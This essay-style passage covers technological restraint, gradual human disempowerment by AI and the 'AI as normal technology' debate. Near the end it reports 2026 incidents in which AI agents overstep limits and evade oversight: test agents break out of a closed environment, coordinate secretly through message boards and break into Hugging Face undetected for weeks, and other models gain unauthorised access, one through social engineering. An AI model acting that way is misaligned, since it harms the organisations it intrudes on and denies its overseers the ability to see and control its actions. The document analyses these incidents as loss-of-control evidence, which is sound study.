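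A company can also keep a model from the public without giving it up. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report, describes employees at both companies who thought some new models might never be released. One option under discussion was to use them only inside the laboratories. That would prevent customers from depending on them, but the developer might come to depend on them for its own research. Anthropic said that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk.

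### What made restraint easier

Having a substitute mattered in every case. The Amish had the telephone in the shed, refrigerator makers had other gases, and Germany had coal, wind and imports. The early farmers in Britain who apparently gave up cereals had cattle, and people waiting for a new AI model still had the old one. Germany's substitutes made it possible to give up nuclear power, but they did not make the decision wise.

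Limiting a technology early helps, but timing matters less if a substitute becomes available. The Amish banned telephones from their houses before many families relied on them. Governments limited CFCs half a century after manufacturers began using them, and the limits still worked because manufacturers could switch to other gases without most people noticing a difference in their refrigerators.

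A technology is also easier to limit when few producers have to change. DuPont and a few other companies made most of the world's CFCs, and four companies ran Germany's reactors. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, which makes those models easier to limit, although this may not last as computing gets cheaper.

Visible harm makes restraint more likely. It moved governments to act on ozone and nuclear power, and the break-ins of 2026 had a similar effect on AI companies. But it does not make people more likely to restrain the right technology, because the harm they notice is not always the greatest. The Fukushima accident was televised around the world, while deaths from coal smoke appear only in statistics.

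The main weakness of the AI pauses was that they were hard to verify. If rivals cannot tell whether a company has stopped, its pause gives them little reason to stop too. Tokugawa Japan could limit the use of firearms partly because one government had power over all the domains. No government has that power over every AI developer, so a coordinated slowdown would require a way to verify compliance across borders.

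### Whether history shows that restraint is common

Listing only successes can make restraint look easy. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has tried to widen the evidence by collecting about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though he says that many still need further study. His essay in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust" weapons and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. English investors also neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

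Maas argues that people also tend to underestimate how often states have held back from a technology. They remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but give little or no thought to weapons that nobody built. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when officials gave it up because of its risks, a treaty or a quarrel between departments.

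A longer list of successes does not solve the problem, and some of the entries are doubtful. Maas's essay includes a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, although villagers kept thousands of guns. It also claims that American buyers turned away from early electric cars because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the limited range of batteries explains this at least as well. In *No True Scotland*, Maas defends including cases from very different societies, since no clear line separates a technological society from any other. That is reasonable if the question is whether restraint can happen at all, but cases from economies and rivalries like today's deserve more weight when estimating how likely it is now.

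A fairer test would include every case of one kind, whatever the outcome. The record of nuclear weapons programmes comes close to this. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so between 70 and 80 per cent of the programmes did not leave a state with a lasting arsenal. That is far more restraint than many people expected in the 1950s, although some of the states that ended up without weapons had barely begun and others relied on an ally's weapons instead.

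Counting the states that hold back can also mislead when a single exception is enough to cause the harm. If ten developers each have a 90 per cent chance of holding back and decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is about 35 per cent. Inspections or a binding law could raise that chance by making the decisions depend on one another.

Maas expects restraint to be harder for AI than for many of the technologies on his list. Developers often abandoned projects that needed years of spending before they produced anything useful, or that a single institution owned and could cancel. But AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next, and if one company cancels a project, several others are already building something similar.

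## What changes when machines can replace the people who run them

Wheat needs farmers, cars need drivers, and the steam engines in Butler's novel needed stokers, so anyone who wanted the harvest or the engine's power had to keep enough people alive and willing to work. AI may be able to do the work that made people necessary. If so, the comparison with crops could fail, because wheat could never replace the farmers who grew it.

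### The case for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. They make six claims, each building on the ones before.

They begin by claiming that today's institutions give people much of what they want but aren't guaranteed to. Anyone with a little money in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of farmers, shippers and baristas have their own reasons to supply it. But markets have also supplied slaves, and governments have taken away property and rights.

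Kulveit and colleagues claim that people keep institutions useful to them in two ways. They exercise explicit control on purpose, by voting, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from being needed. A government that relies on its people for taxes, officials and soldiers has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far. Even a dictator needs police who will follow his orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

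In the economy, the two kinds of control support each other. Most people can influence what companies produce because they have wages to spend, and they have wages because companies need their work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the United States' gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, though some other measures show a fall since about 2000.

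Kulveit and colleagues claim that both kinds of control would weaken if AI took over people's work. People who lose their jobs have less to spend and cannot pressure an employer by striking. A government with automated police would not have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd.

The fourth claim concerns harm that institutions already reward. Websites, for example, earn more by holding people's attention, and they test different versions of a page to see which holds it best. AI could search much more thoroughly for the human weaknesses that websites exploit this way.

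The fifth claim is that a loss of influence in one area can spread to others. A company can use its profits to lobby for weaker rules and then make more profit. Attempts to help can also spread the loss. If AI took most jobs and the government supported everyone by taxing AI companies, people would have enough to live on but little leverage over a government that could threaten to cut off their income.

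Last, Kulveit and colleagues claim that these losses together could leave people unable to command resources, influence events, or perhaps even feed themselves. They think this could end in human extinction, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that destroyed the communities that held it would usually disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and read most of what circulated, a harmful idea could keep spreading without its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, later models were trained on those posts, and a few lines of text can now produce a similar character in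 another company's model. Sydney is only a partial example of what they fear, because it has done little harm and people did most of the spreading.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Suppose a country has a national income of £100 billion, of which £60 billion goes to wages and £40 billion to profits. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. It spends £5 billion a year on schools and clinics, without which wages would fall by a third. Then AI takes over most of the work. National income doubles, but wages fall to £20 billion.

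| £ billion | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 36 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 42 |
| Tax lost by closing schools and clinics | 6 | 2 |
| Tax lost in a one-month general strike | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Before AI, even a ruler who cared only about revenue would keep schools and clinics open, because closing them would save him £5 billion but lose him £6 billion. Once AI can replace workers, closing them would gain him £3 billion. A general strike before AI would have stopped nearly all production and cost him a twelfth of a year's revenue. With AI still running, the same strike would cost him little more than 1 per cent of a year's revenue.

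If the country is a democracy, its government can now afford better schools than before, and it has good reason to provide them as long as voters can remove it. But the people in the example have lost the protection they had even under a ruler who did not care about them. How they are treated then depends on whether their votes still have force when little else backs those votes.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need less from their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how much oil weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it tended to make governments less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that it generally did not. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and has remained one. Even the richest oil states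 still need people as officials and soldiers, so they provide only a partial test.

Being needed has also protected people less than the argument suggests. Early kings needed farmers so badly that they went to war for captives, and plantation owners in the Americas depended entirely on the people they enslaved. In Qatar today, foreigners do most of the work, but citizens receive most of the benefits of the country's oil and gas. People gain influence from being needed only if they can withhold what others need, by leaving, striking or refusing to fight. AI would therefore mainly threaten the influence of people who can do this, including most workers in democracies.

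### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People in their account lose their jobs and influence but hardly react. Jedlička expects them to argue about what is happening, organise and fight back, as machine-breakers did in the nineteenth century and striking Hollywood writers did in 2023. He thinks many of the workers AI displaces will be highly skilled and so better able to organise. He also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union may cushion the loss of jobs better than the United States, for example, while China can control both AI companies and public debate more tightly.

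Jedlička adds that people may react to powerful AI before it exists. If enough of them expect and fear it, their governments may restrict AI so heavily that powerful AI is never built. He calls this a "social singularity", to distinguish it from the technological singularity, a supposed point at which AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

The historical evidence for his point about resistance is stronger than he claims when he describes the direct effects of machine-breaking as often short-lived. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, English farm labourers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. The courts had 19 people hanged and sent nearly 500 to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that the riots helped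 to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831.

The labourers still had some bargaining power, because farmers who could thresh without them in winter needed them for the next harvest. Hollywood studios likewise needed writers in 2023, and after a 148-day strike they agreed to limits on their use of AI. A strike by people whom AI had completely replaced would cost their employers nothing. Resistance is therefore likely to work best while AI has replaced few people, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see, which is a version of the Collingridge dilemma.

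Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and policing to make protest less effective. They also discuss government measures such as requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. Each measure gives up some of the benefits of AI, so companies and countries would have an incentive to evade it, and that incentive would grow as AI became more useful. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

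The laws, strikes and company pauses of recent years show that societies do react to AI, which makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but they don't show that the people who resist will win. Jedlička himself accepts that people could lose power gradually for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

### Whether a smaller share means a worse life

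People can lose power relative to others without becoming poorer. Britain's landed aristocracy dominated Parliament in 1800 and had lost most of its power by 1950, but its members could by then expect to live longer and get better medical care than their ancestors. If people's share of the economy fell from 100 per cent to 5 per cent while the economy grew fortyfold, they would have twice as much as before. They could live on investments, rents or pensions, as many retired people do now.

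Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen and call it relative disempowerment. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever to make and share their art but little influence over the countries they live in. They also use the example of the aristocracy to make a different point, citing a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge. Landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning shares in AI companies might not keep people in charge either.

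Growth may not protect people if AI companies want the same scarce resources. Suppose a family earns £30,000 a year and spends £12,000 on food, housing and energy. AI doubles the family's income to £60,000, but AI companies bid so much for land and electricity that the same necessities cost six times as much, or £72,000. The family could no longer afford them, even if films, medical advice and everything else that AI produces were free.

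British aristocrats also lost power to people who needed much the same things as they did and who continued to enforce the aristocrats' property rights. Russian aristocrats, by contrast, lost both their power and their estates in 1917. A group without power can live well as long as those in charge respect its rights, but it can do very little if they stop.

The decline of the aristocracy seems good mainly because so many other people gained from it. Some people think AI systems could have interests that matter morally, in which case the AI systems' gains might matter too. If they have no such interests, nobody would gain from people's loss of power except the few who kept theirs. Either way, the population would have lost control over its future, even if it lived comfortably.

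### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that AI will make people unnecessary. Their "normal" technologies can include transformative ones, such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI's main effects to take decades and think people can remain in control of it without drastic new policies.

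Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. Each step takes time, however quickly researchers work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity brought little measurable gain in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further. An AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In the tests, it had used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

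Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. Factory workers went through a similar change when they went from making things by hand to running machines. Lorry drivers already inspect the vehicle, secure the load, make repairs and deal with customers as well as drive, and much of this will be harder to automate than motorway driving. As machines make one kind of work cheap, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to work that machines cannot yet do.

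In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but according to Prospect it employs 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect the change to be gradual, so saying that it will be slow is not a good reply to them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. If people lost their place in the economy over 60 years, they would still have lost it. The disagreement is about whether there will always be enough work that people do better than machines.

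Supervising AI may not keep as many people employed. If one person can supervise AI systems that do the work of 50, an industry would have to produce 50 times as much to employ as many people as before. Machines could also do some of the supervising, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves suggest that simple, reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones. They also admit that if a person has to approve every decision, the approval either becomes a formality or puts the company at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. They expect companies to keep people in control anyway, since badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes, and they want regulation to cover cases where someone else pays for the mistakes. This is plausible for a delivery firm, but it does not answer all of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Soldiers who can refuse orders are one of the main protections people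 might lose, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI.

They deserve credit for making testable predictions. One is that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They argue that earlier tests of persuasion do not show whether this is right. In one study, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could be persuaded to donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often donate willingly, so this does not show that AI can talk them into something dangerous.

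Lee argues in *Are We Losing Control?*, much as Watson and Brezovec do, that people have never controlled technology and can only nudge it. But votes, strikes and boycotts are nudges, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose even this influence.

### How much harm a normal technology can do

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, many people could be worse off for a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. In the early 1840s, life expectancy at birth was about 41 in England and Wales but only in the twenties in Manchester and Liverpool, largely because so many young children died. A weaver who lost his trade in 1810 probably did not live to see the gains later generations enjoyed.

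Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny this. They mention the harsh working conditions and inequality of the Industrial Revolution, and think normal AI could bring large job losses, mass surveillance and a decline in democracy. They consider these dangers more important than an AI takeover, though unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

New technology does not always cause harm on this scale. Vaccines and clean water helped most people quickly, and neither put large numbers of people out of work or gave employers more power over them. Technologies that change how people earn a living have a worse record, and AI is one of them. The British recovery also depended partly on people still being needed. Factory workers could form unions and strike, and they eventually won the vote. If AI replaced people more thoroughly than the power loom did, the grandchildren of those it replaced might not have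 the same means of improving their position.

### Systems that can pursue goals

Unlike wheat, AI systems can pursue goals, so they might be able to control something in Dennett's sense.

Some scholars think this misdescribes AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that people should think of large models less as intelligent agents than as technologies like writing, print and internet search, which give people access to information that others have collected. On this view, asking whether a language model is in charge makes little more sense than asking whether a library is.

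The comparison works well for a model that answers questions, but less well for an AI agent, a model that can use tools and carry out a task in many steps. If one method fails, an agent can try another, so its actions depend on its goal as well as its instructions. An agent that reliably found ways to get a computer into the state its goal required would pass most of Dennett's test, although trying different methods doesn't prove that it wants anything in the way a person does.

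On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Elmira's *When AI Escapes*, OpenAI said less than a week later that the attack had come from its own system during a test, and the next week Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, also during tests.

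The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary on the attack by OpenAI's agents, says that Hugging Face reported it to the FBI without knowing who was behind it. The agents had secretly communicated through message boards. One wrote, "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" before it broke out of its closed test environment. Dean Ball, OpenAI's vice-president for strategic futures, found it exceptionally troubling that the agents had operated undetected for weeks.

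The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of that summer's incidents at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. In one, a Claude agent used social engineering, or tricking people into giving access, during a test permitted by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. The Institute for Security and Technology stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the actions in any of the three incidents.

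OpenAI had lost control of its agents for a time, because it could not steer them without knowing what they were doing, and the agents had gained some control over another company's computers. No earlier technology in Butler's argument could have done this, since a runaway engine can cause damage but cannot find a way around its brakes.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently. The OpenAI agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability, so they had the skills and a reason to look for weaknesses. They ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and the companies were able to pause some of their work afterwards. The agents did not gain control over any population or government.

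The Foundation for American Innovation compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in the code made it copy itself far too often, and within hours it had crippled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The shock led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, though a wider system for responding to attacks took years to build. The foundation argues that the Hugging Face attack could be a similar warning that does relatively little damage. The sociologist Charles Perrow uses the term "normal accident" for a failure that complicated systems make almost inevitable.

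When Morris lost control of his program, it did not gain control of anything, because it had no goals and only repeated the same steps. The OpenAI agents shared information and changed their methods, which makes accidents with such agents harder to predict and contain. Outsiders may also learn less about these accidents. Fortune (2026) pointed out in March that AI developers, unlike the operators of critical infrastructure, did not have to allow outside investigations. A criminal who released agents deliberately would not publish a report.

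Gradual disempowerment does not require any of this misbehaviour, because AI systems that did exactly what their owners asked could still replace workers, officials and soldiers. But replacing them would make misbehaviour more dangerous. A government with no staff left to run its hospitals or pay its pensions might hesitate to switch off faulty agents, as the managers of a port with no fallback might.

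### How far AI has replaced people

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that developers were already relying heavily on AI to build new AI systems in 2025. They expected its role to keep growing gradually, and thought this more likely than AI suddenly beginning to improve itself. They also doubted that more research always brings faster progress. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects, found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. AI that mainly increased the number of papers might therefore speed up progress less than expected.

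Exam results are a poor guide to whether AI can replace a professional. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam, which rewards recalling memorised information, the skill language models are best at. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is easy to test AI on sorting legal requests by subject, because there are clear right answers. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but AI's ability to do this is much harder to test, because the work takes judgement and reasonable lawyers may disagree about how to do it.

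Reliability is a separate problem from skill. An AI agent that gets each step of a task right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), agents' reliability has lagged behind their accuracy, and a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others therefore proposes measuring the two separately. An employer can replace a person only if a system is reliable enough to leave alone, or if checking its work costs less than doing the work.

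Many people can use AI without handing over much of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in August 2024. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study predates the AI agents of 2026, so the share may be much higher now.

The wider economy shows few signs of mass replacement. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a follow-up to their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of the American figures. Growth had been about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. These figures fit Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction of slow change, but they would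 probably look much the same early in a gradual disempowerment. A better test would be whether wages' share of national income falls for many years, and whether governments come to rely much less on taxing wages.

Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that in most of the professions researchers had studied, AI gave people modest help and did not replace them, but that copywriters and translators had already suffered substantial job losses. Kulveit and colleagues warn that employers and students may stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, even before it can. Those skills would then disappear when older staff retired, as could happen in the automated plants Bainbridge described.
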